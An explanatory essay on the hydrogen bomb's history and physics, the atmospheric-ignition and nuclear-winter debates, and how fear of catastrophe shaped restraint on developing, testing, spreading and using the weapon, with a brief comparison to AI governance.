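# The Hydrogen Bomb and Restraint: Why Thermonuclear Weapons Changed How Societies Limit Technology

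## What a hydrogen bomb is and what restraint means

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission explosion to ignite the fusion of light atomic nuclei. The United States first tested one in the megaton range, with the force of millions of tons of TNT, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955. Many writers have since treated the weapon as a turning point in how societies deal with technology. They believe its destructive power forced scientists, governments and publics to find new ways to restrain an invention, and that they might do so again with other dangerous inventions.

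### Fission, fusion and yield

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as that of uranium or plutonium, into lighter ones. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. According to the American Institute of Physics timeline *Nuclear Fission*, they sent the results to their colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped Nazi persecution and was in Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch quickly worked out that the nucleus had split. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so in a large enough lump of uranium the reaction speeds up by itself. A fission weapon, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from this chain reaction.

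In fusion, light nuclei join to form a heavier one, and this too releases energy. In *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Hans Bethe (1950) explained to lay readers why fusion is so much harder to start than fission. A neutron has no electric charge, so even a slow one can enter a uranium nucleus without being repelled. Two light nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in bulk matter requires a temperature of many millions of degrees. Even at the centre of the sun, the reaction is so slow that only about 1 per cent of the sun's hydrogen turns into helium in a billion years. On earth the heat escapes almost at once, so the reaction in a bomb has to take place in millionths of a second. Bethe dismissed the fear that a hydrogen bomb might set the atmosphere or the oceans alight, because the earth is far too small to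 hold the heat in.

In 1950, an atomic bomb was the most promising source of the heat needed to start fusion, according to *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), written by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. David Lilienthal (1949), in a memorandum to President Truman printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, compared the fission bomb to a match that lights the fusion fuel. A state that wants a thermonuclear weapon therefore needs a fission weapon first, so control over uranium and plutonium might be enough to control both. The committee staff raised that possibility but did not settle it.

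The proposed American hydrogen bomb, which its planners called the Super, was to release energy by fusing a heavy form of hydrogen. Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners expected a pound of this fuel to yield about as much energy as a pound of fission fuel. The Super differed from fission bombs because its builders could keep adding cheap fuel, with no inherent upper limit on the size of the explosion. Newspapers of the time tended to explain the new bomb's power with Einstein's equation E = mc², which gives the energy (E) released when mass (m) disappears, c being the speed of light. Fission turns about 0.1 per cent of the mass of a uranium nucleus into energy, while the fusion of four ordinary hydrogen nuclei into helium turns 0.7 per cent. This comparison is misleading because ordinary hydrogen fuses far too slowly for a bomb.

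Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT (by convention 10¹² calories, or about 4.2 × 10¹² joules), and a megaton is a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and the largest pure fission bomb the United States tested yielded 500 kilotons. The thermonuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The damage an explosion causes grows more slowly than its yield.

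A bomb can use some fusion without being a hydrogen bomb in the sense relevant here. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested such a weapon, with a yield of 400 kilotons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, does not count it as a "true" hydrogen bomb, because its designers could not have scaled it up into the megaton range. Its yield was lower than that of the biggest American fission bomb.

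### From the discovery of fission to the test ban

Two American bodies, the Atomic Energy Commission and its General Advisory Committee, appear throughout this history. The Commission, a civilian agency with five commissioners, took charge of the country's nuclear weapons programme under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The same act established the committee. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) describes it as nine civilians whom the President appointed to advise on scientific and technical matters. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired it until 1952.

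| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find the first evidence of fission |
| August 1945 | The United States destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki with fission weapons |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first fission weapon, of about 22 kilotons |
| January 1950 | President Truman announces that the United States will work on a hydrogen bomb |
| November 1952 | First American multimegaton test, Ivy Mike, 10 megatons |
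| March 1954 | Castle Bravo, 15 megatons, spreads heavy fallout across the Pacific |
| November 1955 | First Soviet test in the megaton range |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the limited test ban |

The yield of the first Soviet fission test comes from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test*. Descriptions of the 1955 test vary. Wellerstein's 2012 chronology calls it multimegaton. His *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) is more exact: Soviet designers had built a 3-megaton bomb and fired it at half strength, partly to limit fallout, the radioactive material that comes down after an explosion. Atomic Archive's *Joe 6/RDS-37* gives the yield as 1.6 megatons. The difference matters little for the power of the design, but "megaton-range" is the safer description of the explosion. An aircraft could drop the 1955 bomb, whereas the Mike device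 of 1952 weighed more than 50 tons and served only to prove the principle.

Less than seven years passed between the Berlin experiment and Hiroshima, and less than three between Truman's announcement and a 10-megaton explosion. The Soviet Union followed three years later. The first treaty to limit testing came almost eight years after that, when both rivals had long had the weapon.

The hydrogen bomb is also a good case for studying restraint because physicists saw that it might be possible years before anyone could build it, which left time to argue. There had been little such argument over the fission bomb. Wellerstein doubts that anyone with the authority to drop the fission bomb agonised beforehand, and he thinks many scientists saw the hydrogen bomb as their chance to hold the moral debate they had missed.

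### The argument in three claims

The view that thermonuclear weapons changed how societies limit technology consists of three claims, called here the catastrophe claim, the institutions claim and the transfer claim. Each claim after the first depends on the one before it.

The catastrophe claim is that the hydrogen bomb threatened catastrophe, where earlier inventions had threatened only costs. A cost is harm that a society can absorb, learn from and correct afterwards. Factory smoke and railway accidents are costs, however many people they kill. A catastrophe is harm so large or so irreversible that there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. The claim is as old as the debate over the weapon. In October 1949, three years before any such bomb existed, the majority of the General Advisory Committee (1949) placed it in "a totally different category from an atomic bomb" and called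 its existence an intolerable threat to the future of the human race. In March 1955 Winston Churchill, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that an "immense gulf" lay between the two weapons (Hansard, 1955). He said that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had left events within human control, and that the hydrogen bomb had not.

Well-informed people disagreed even at the time about how much the hydrogen bomb mattered. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy contrasted the views of Bethe and Robert Bacher, a physicist and former commissioner. Bethe judged the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs to be as great as the step from conventional explosives to atomic ones, while Bacher thought that laymen grossly overrated the hydrogen bomb's military effectiveness. Not everyone who opposed the weapon did so because of its power. Lilienthal argued to Truman that it could do no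 significant damage to Russia beyond what the fission weapons already in the stockpile could do. This is a reason for restraint, but it is close to the opposite of the catastrophe claim, because it implies that the weapon would add too little to be worth building.

The institutions claim is that the prospect of catastrophe led people to create new forms of restraint, such as test bans, inspection of nuclear materials and a settled expectation that nobody will use the weapons. To establish it, one has to show that the institutions were new and that fear of catastrophe brought them about. Timing is one difficulty, because the Atomic Energy Act and the first United Nations plan for international control predate the hydrogen bomb. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that the wording of both already allowed for such a weapon. At least some of the institutions were therefore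 a response to the fission bomb.

A further difficulty is that people who accepted the catastrophe claim disagreed about what followed from it. The advisory committee's majority concluded that the United States should not develop the Super. Churchill described the danger at least as strongly, but in the same speech he told the Commons that Britain had started to make its own hydrogen bomb. Until there was a trustworthy disarmament agreement with effective inspection, he thought the only sane policy was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation.

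The transfer claim is that if fear of catastrophe produced restraint once, it could do so again, for instance over engineered viruses or artificial intelligence. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of AI, gives it cautious support in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists many technologies that governments or inventors delayed, dropped or never built, and argues that people underestimate how often this happens because weapons that nobody built are easily forgotten. But he also warns that several conditions that favoured restraint in the past look weak or absent for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. One of their reasons is that nuclear weapons are unique in history, because a state either has them or does not, and even an old, crude one changes the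 state's standing in the world.

In 1949 Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners could see no peacetime use for the hydrogen bomb's reaction or the materials it required, so a government that renounced the bomb would have given up only a weapon. Most technologies that people now compare with it are dual-use, with both peaceful and harmful uses, so renouncing them would mean giving up far more. This difference affects how far lessons from the hydrogen bomb apply to them.

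### Five kinds of restraint

Restraint here means deciding not to research, develop, test, spread or use a technology that is, or may be, within reach. A country without physicists or uranium therefore shows no restraint when it fails to build a bomb. In practice, restraint is hard to distinguish from incapacity. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that later observers often assume an abandoned project could never have worked, when the people who stopped it had other reasons. It is just as easy to mistake incapacity for restraint, since a government may present a technical failure as a matter of principle.

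The five verbs in the definition stand for five different decisions, and the nuclear record differs sharply from one to the next.

- Restraint on research means not seeking the knowledge at all. It has been rare in nuclear physics. Hahn and Strassmann's results were in print within weeks, and even the General Advisory Committee, in advising against the Super, allowed that further theoretical study could be useful.
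- Restraint on development means not turning knowledge into a working device. For the hydrogen bomb it failed in Washington, in Moscow and in London. For nuclear weapons in general the record is better: Verfassungsblog counts roughly 31 to 38 national programmes that governments began or considered, and they gave up the majority. The count is generous, since a government that only considered a bomb gave up much less than South Africa, which built several and then dismantled them.
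- Restraint on testing means not setting off the device. The General Advisory Committee saw no experiment short of an actual test that would show whether a given design worked, so a ban on tests would also have been a brake on development. The 1963 treaty came too late for that. It ended the three signatories' tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left them free to continue underground.
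- Restraint on spread means not passing the technology to others, or not acquiring it from them. Here the outcome is striking. Jet engines, radar, microwave ovens and electronic computers also date from the 1940s and are now everywhere, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the knowledge got out quickly and countries of modest means have managed to build the bomb.
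- Restraint on use means not firing the weapon in war. No state has done so since the destruction of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

Restraint was thus weakest at the beginning of the chain, where it would have prevented the most, and strongest at the end. The claim that nuclear weapons "led to restraint" can be true of one link and false of another. One kind of restraint can also work against another. Churchill's policy gave up restraint on development for the sake of restraint on use, since a country can threaten retaliation only with weapons it has.

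The timing of restraint also matters. In 1950 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suggested that it may be easier never to build a weapon than to get rid of one that exists. As an example, they noted that a country that has produced bomb material can declare most of it to inspectors and hide the rest, and that each further year of production without controls makes the hidden part harder to find. This problem already existed for the fission bomb but was still much smaller for the hydrogen bomb, and the staff warned that the opportunity for early restraint might pass once the hydrogen bomb existed.

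## How large the destruction could become

The General Advisory Committee put the hydrogen bomb in a category of its own in large part because its explosion had no upper limit. Once designers had found a way to start the fusion reaction, the committee thought, only the need to deliver the bomb would limit the size of the explosion.

### Cheap fuel and no upper limit

A fission bomb has a practical limit because a large enough lump of its fuel starts a chain reaction by itself. Designers must keep the fuel below that amount until detonation, which becomes harder with every kilogram they add. Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen intended for the Super, has no such critical amount, so a tank of any size does nothing until something ignites it. Once it was ignited, the committee reasoned, the energy and radioactive products would be proportional to the amount of deuterium.

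According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), physicists understood from the beginning that fusion fuel would cost cents per gram, while fission fuel cost hundreds of dollars. Since a gram of either yields roughly the same energy, the extra energy from deuterium, the fusion fuel, was about ten thousand times cheaper. But igniting the deuterium would still require a fission bomb and, the committee thought, some tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen that was very hard to produce. Because the design was so vague, the committee could not say whether a Super would destroy a square mile more cheaply than fission bombs.

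Official estimates of the possible yield were already enormous during the war. In December 1944, a committee under the physical chemist Richard Tolman advised that weapons ten thousand times as powerful as fission bombs might be feasible. In May 1945, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon, Oppenheimer told a government panel that the Super might have the force of 10 to 100 million tons of TNT. Later tests fell within his range, with the Mike test of 1952 at the bottom and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, in the middle.

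The General Advisory Committee expected that a weapon carried by aircraft would be limited to some hundreds of times the power of existing bombs, enough to damage hundreds of square miles. It saw no technical limit on the power of a bomb carried by ship or submarine. The committee had no working design at the time and gave the project only a better than even chance of success within five years, but later tests confirmed its reasoning about the fuel.

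### How damage grows with yield

Damage grows more slowly than yield because a blast wave spreads through a volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. A bomb with eight times the energy therefore produces a given pressure at only twice the distance. If Y is the yield, R the radius within which the blast reaches that pressure and A the area inside it, then

R ∝ Y^(1/3) and A ∝ R² ∝ Y^(2/3).

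The area a bomb damages grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 100 times the energy damages about 21 times the area, and 1,000 times the energy damages 100 times the area. The majority of the General Advisory Committee wrote that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the existing atomic bomb and damage 20 to 100 times the area. They did not show their calculations, but their figures match this rule almost exactly. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who signed a separate opinion, estimated the area at 150 to about 1,000 square miles, or more.

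The table applies the law to four explosions and one proposal, and gives the results as multiples of Hiroshima. The yield of the 1961 test of the bomb later nicknamed Tsar Bomba comes from *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, by the physicists Wiescher and Langanke (2024).

| Explosion | Yield | Energy (Hiroshima = 1) | Blast radius | Blast area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
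| Ivy Mike, 1952 | 10 megatons | 670 | 8.7 | 76 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Soviet test, 1961 | 50 megatons | 3,300 | 15 | 220 |
| Teller's proposal, never built | 10,000 megatons | 670,000 | 87 | 7,600 |

The ratios are calculated as if each bomb exploded at the height that suits its size. Mike and Bravo exploded at the surface, so their ratios show what bombs of that size could do rather than the actual effects of the tests.

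The proposal in the last row came from Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most persistent advocate among American physicists. In 1954, a few months after Castle Bravo, he suggested a 10,000-megaton bomb to the General Advisory Committee. The blast law is unreliable at that size because the zone of destruction would be many times wider than the atmosphere is deep, and much of the energy would escape into space. Still, the proposal shows that Teller took literally the idea that a hydrogen bomb's size has no limit.

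Blast is also the effect that grows most slowly with yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so in perfectly clear air the area a bomb can set on fire grows almost in proportion to its yield, although haze, hills and buildings reduce that area. The amount of radioactive products grows in full proportion to yield. Comparing bombs by blast area alone therefore understates the added effects of a very large one.

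The same law, however, gives military planners a reason to avoid giant bombs. Ten one-megaton bombs cover more than twice the blast area of a single ten-megaton bomb. Accuracy matters even more, because a warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield to hit it with the same pressure. As missiles became more accurate and began carrying several warheads each, armed forces moved to smaller weapons. The United States finished dismantling its last nine-megaton bombs in 2011, and most of its missile warheads now yield between about 90 and 455 kilotons.

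These warheads are still thermonuclear. The committee had not foreseen them and saw no chance that smaller Supers would be an economical alternative to fission weapons. But fusion gave armed forces large numbers of compact warheads, each with many times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had little interest in a bomb of unlimited yield, which had alarmed the committee most.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

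The scaling law holds only if an explosion ends when the bomb has used up its own fuel. In 1942 some physicists were not sure it would. Air is mostly nitrogen, sea water contains hydrogen, and the nuclei of both can release energy by fusing. If a bomb heated the air enough for nitrogen to fuse, and that fusion heated the next layer of air in the same way, the reaction might spread around the world.

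Wiescher and Langanke relate that Teller raised the danger at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. His first, very rough equations had suggested that a fusion bomb might even ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. According to Galison and Bernstein, more realistic calculations at the time of the meeting already indicated that such a bomb would not do this. Oppenheimer nevertheless took the train to see Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, and they discussed it at a lake in Michigan. Nautilus dates this visit to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos, but 1942 fits the Berkeley meeting better. Compton later recalled that they thought more experiments were necessary.

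Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute", and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. The physicist Emil Konopinski then worked through the problem. Teller credited him with proving that a thermonuclear reaction on earth could not spread under any circumstances, according to *The Work of Many Men*, Time's summary of Teller's own history of the hydrogen bomb. By the time of Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, the subject had become a joke, and Fermi offered bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test.

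The calculation that survives in full is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, and records the reasoning more completely than anything the scientists are known to have had on the day of the test. The report compares energy gains with energy losses.

The gain comes from fusion. The three men chose the most dangerous reaction they could find, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts, a little under a tenth of the energy of one fission. Wherever they were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every collision hard enough to overcome the nuclei's electrical repulsion led to fusion,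 and that some weaker collisions did too.

The heated air loses energy through radiation. The new helium nuclei transfer energy to the nuclei around them, which pass some of it to the electrons in the hot gas. Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes the heated region instead of sustaining the reaction. If a region of air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the air cools and the reaction stops.

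The safety factor was the ratio of energy losses to gains. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) explains that at 11 billion degrees the losses were a thousand times the gains. The factor shrank at higher temperatures, reaching its minimum of about 1.6 a little above 100 billion degrees. The physicists found this the one disquieting feature of their result. But a bomb reaches only tens of millions of degrees, and only briefly. It would also have to heat a large body of air at once, or the fast helium nuclei would escape the hot region with their energy. The physicists calculated that the heated region would need a radius of 57 metres. Heating such a sphere to the dangerous temperature would have required a bomb to fission around 1.5 million kilograms of material completely and put all the energy into the air. The electrons in so large a volume would also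 lose energy by colliding with light, which widened the safety margin further.

Bethe wrote in the 1970s that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities"; it was simply impossible. Wiescher and Langanke hold that nobody could call it impossible before Trinity without measured reaction rates, and that the worry persisted throughout the test programme as bombs grew and tests moved under water. Bethe seems to be right about the air. In 1946 Teller and his colleagues had assumed close to the highest reaction rate that physics allows, so measurements were likely to widen the safety margin. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rates, without telling the young experimenters why, and found that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

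The 1946 report was more guarded than Bethe. It allowed for a distant chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. A later recalculation left much less room for doubt. In December 1975 Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, answered a government inquiry after a radiation physicist had revived the fear. Batzel (1975) reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that his staff had simulated a 375-megaton energy source in air, with reaction rates far above the measured ones. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the source's energy. In a model sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, a 500-megaton source gained only 0.006 per cent.

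In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a Sunday supplement that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The figure is often repeated, but the physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report from which it could be derived. When Kent inquired in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Nautilus also casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected an account that made him look reckless.

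If so, the threshold is more revealing than the estimate. A three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone in the world, then about 2.3 billion people, equals an average of about 7,000 deaths, before counting any later generations. Kent argues that to be consistent with the ordinary rules for radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion a year. He also believes that atmospheric ignition was the first mechanism of global catastrophe that anyone seriously considered. The scientists looked for the danger before they ran the experiment, and by Compton's account they were prepared to stop. But they alone judged the evidence and decided how much risk was acceptable, and they did so without the knowledge of the people who would have borne it.

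### Smoke from burning cities

A single bomb, then, cannot ignite the planet. In 1949 the committee's majority worried about a different worldwide danger, the radioactivity from a few very large bombs. The following year the chemist Harrison Brown told American radio listeners that a line of hydrogen bombs across Europe could kill everything in a strip 3,000 miles deep, and the physicist Leo Szilard added that 50 tons of neutrons could produce enough radioactive dust to kill everyone on earth. Time reported that other physicists were annoyed and objected that winds are irregular and that a cloud big enough to cover a continent would be too thin to do much harm. The Castle Bravo test later showed that contamination could travel much farther than the sceptics had supposed, though its fallout came nowhere near what Brown and Szilard had described.

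Most present-day claims of global catastrophe are based instead on the effects of ordinary smoke, which the committee did not mention. The heat of a nuclear explosion starts fires over a wide area, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. There it can block sunlight, which cools the land and reduces rainfall and harvests, even in countries far from the war.

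In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues described this mechanism in the journal Science and called it nuclear winter. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that as little as 100 megatons might have large effects if it fell on cities. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others concluded that they could not rule out human extinction.

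Later groups repeated the work with full climate models. In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot, their estimate for a war fought with the American and Russian arsenals, would cool the world by 7 to 8 °C for several years. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated the same amount of soot in a newer model and again found summer temperatures below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people.

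Robock and his co-workers also modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, with 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They assumed the fires would send 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and in their model this soot cooled the world by about 1.25 °C. The weapons' combined yield was 1.5 megatons, a tenth of Castle Bravo's. Castle Bravo did not cool the earth, because it exploded on a coral reef where there was almost nothing to burn. The cooling depends far more on how many cities burn than on the yield of any one bomb.

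Critics accept that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they dispute how much would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires in the same Indian-Pakistani war, instead of assuming a quantity of soot, and found that most of it stayed too low to have a lasting effect on climate. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a district with too little fuel for a firestorm. There is some evidence that sunlight can warm soot and make it climb further after it leaves the fire. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 that rose by itself high into the stratosphere. This supports one step in the winter models but does not show how much soot a burning modern city would produce.

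The US Congress asked for an independent review in 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report set out four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and did not say how severe the effects of any particular war would be. It also followed the chain of causes from explosion to famine, in which the uncertainty grows at every step. Researchers know little about how much burnable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would wash out. Fires in older cities may be a poor guide, since building materials and fire safety have changed.

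The committee criticised some of the alarming studies. Many had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist, and some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. It also objected to simply assuming the height at which smoke enters the atmosphere. But it still described the danger of sudden cooling, damage to the ozone layer and, in the worst cases, a loss of up to half the light that marine plants need. Its account of the harm is incomplete because fallout lay outside its remit. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross's (2025) article on the report in Arms Control Today, described scientists as divided.

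The move to smaller warheads therefore did not remove the possibility of worldwide harm, though cuts in the number of warheads have probably reduced it. Even a war between two countries that have only fission bombs could cause famine on other continents, if the higher soot estimates are right.

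## Why catastrophe differs from cost, and whether the hydrogen bomb was the first case

The dispute over soot bears on more than the number of deaths. If a nuclear war left working governments on other continents, people there could study what had gone wrong and try to prevent the next war. If it brought down organised society almost everywhere, there might be nobody in a position to do so. Those who think this difference calls for a new kind of control usually reason as follows:

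1. Societies have mostly made dangerous inventions safer by trial and error. Accidents happen, people study them, and rules follow.
2. Trial and error works only if enough people and institutions survive each accident to learn from it.
3. A thermonuclear war could destroy the people and institutions that would have to learn.
4. Restraint on such a war therefore has to come before the harm.

The conclusion leaves open what form the restraint should take. People who accept it have recommended everything from world government to larger arsenals.

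### Learning from accidents

Steam boilers show how trial and error works. High-pressure boilers drove American river boats from the 1810s, and they often burst. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke cites an official count of 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a first law in 1838, a few months after an explosion at Cincinnati had killed well over a hundred. It required inspections but gave the inspectors no standards, and explosions continued. A much stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and deaths fell. Boilers on land remained largely unregulated for another half-century. Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905.

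Trial and error was slow, and thousands of people died in the process, but at every stage enough legislators, engineers and passengers survived to demand something better. The method also included small, deliberate failures. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to burst boilers on purpose and find out why they failed. A defender of nuclear weapons could say that test explosions served the same purpose.

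The German philosopher Günther Anders rejected that comparison. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he argued that a trial counts as an experiment only if its effects stay inside the laboratory. Hydrogen bomb tests had already contaminated Japanese fishermen and might be harming people not yet born, so he considered them historical events rather than experiments. Another difficulty is that a test explosion can show what a bomb does to an atoll but not how two frightened governments with thousands of bombs will behave in a crisis. Nobody can rehearse such a crisis on a small scale with real weapons.

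The argument also applies to less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A single hydrogen bomb dropped on a city might kill millions, but most of the world would survive and might well be horrified enough to ban the weapon. Even that would be a cost in the sense used here, though the word is inadequate for so many deaths. Only a war with many weapons could leave no chance to correct the mistake, so the argument applies more to large arsenals ready for use than to the invention of the hydrogen bomb.

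### A risk that can happen only once

Suppose that the chance of a terminal event, one that leaves nobody able to recover and learn, is p in any one year, and that it never changes. The chance of getting through n years is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent each year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true chance.

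| Yearly chance of the event | Chance of getting through 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

A risk that looks tolerable for a year, or for one president's term, can be intolerable over a century. The lack of data makes it especially hard to manage. An inspector responsible for a thousand boilers, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of bursting, sees about ten explosions a year and soon finds out whether a new valve helps. There is only one world, and no series of terminal events to learn from, so nobody can find out in time that the rate is too high.

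The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. If the yearly chance had been 0.1 per cent, that figure would have been 92 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one. Some philosophers consider such a record even weaker evidence when the event would kill everyone, because anyone alive to consult the record would see no such event in it, whatever the risk had been.

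A weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every twenty years, the chance of avoiding the event for the first century would be about 75 per cent, and the chance of avoiding it forever would be only slightly lower. The long-term outcome depends on whether people can reduce the risk without first suffering the event.

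People can learn something about the causes of nuclear war from false alarms and from confrontations that stop short of war, because people survive them. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. But near misses are much harder to interpret than burst boilers. One official may take a false alarm as proof that the safeguards work, while another may think that only luck prevented a war. Nobody can learn from a terminal war after it has happened, but people can learn more about what might cause one than the argument implies.

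### Jaspers and Anders on fear

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers described the change from cost to catastrophe in a 1956 radio talk and a 1958 book, translated as *The Future of Mankind*. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) describes his view that stupidity and malice had always had limited consequences but could now ruin all humanity. He considered annihilation likely, and he did not expect politicians or treaties alone to prevent it.

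Jaspers accepted that terror might postpone nuclear war. According to Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, he denied that it could do so for ever. He thought miscalculation, desperation or suicidal intent would eventually bring the war about unless people abolished war itself. His argument is a verbal version of the survival calculation, and it also assumes that the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. Disaster is then certain in the long run, but it may be avoidable if the risk keeps falling.

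Jaspers called for a moral transformation in response to the bomb, but for trial and error in the nuclear power industry. He trusted experts to make reactors safe, although he knew about the 1957 accident at the Windscale plant in England and the unsolved problem of nuclear waste. Andrén finds this trust surprising in so critical a thinker. It is at least consistent with the distinction between cost and catastrophe, since people can survive a reactor accident and improve the next design.

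In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, from the spring of 1956, Anders divided history into three periods according to what people could truthfully say about death. For most of history, they could say that all men are mortal. With the extermination camps, they could say that all men are exterminable, and with the bomb, that mankind as a whole is exterminable. The bomb also threatened the past, because nobody would be left to remember it.

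Anders saw the danger in the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. He wrote that a person can repent of one murder and perhaps picture ten, but has no difficulty destroying a hundred thousand people. Very large crimes are therefore easier to commit than small ones, because the usual inhibitions depend on picturing the result. Modern organisation widens the gap because each worker conscientiously does one limited job and nobody oversees the whole, so their combined work may end mankind. If Anders was right, trial and error breaks down even before the disaster, because the warning signs do not alarm the people they should.

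Anders's remedy was to train the imagination and to have what he called "the courage to be afraid". He expected no final solution, because even if governments scrapped every bomb, they would still know how to build another. The only possible aim was therefore to avoid using the weapon for as long as mankind existed. That is a harder demand than early restraint on development. By this reasoning, stopping the hydrogen bomb in 1949 would have gained time but would not have removed the danger permanently.

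The evidence for the gap is mixed. The General Advisory Committee pictured the consequences of the Super clearly enough to advise against it before anyone had seen one explode. President Truman's reaction to the atomic bomb only partly fits Anders's view. In *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, a history of arms control, Krepon writes that aides showed Truman photographs of the ruins of Hiroshima within two days of the attack. Soon after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He could imagine the destruction, but only after he had seen the pictures, and he does not seem to have felt the same about cities burned by ordinary bombs.

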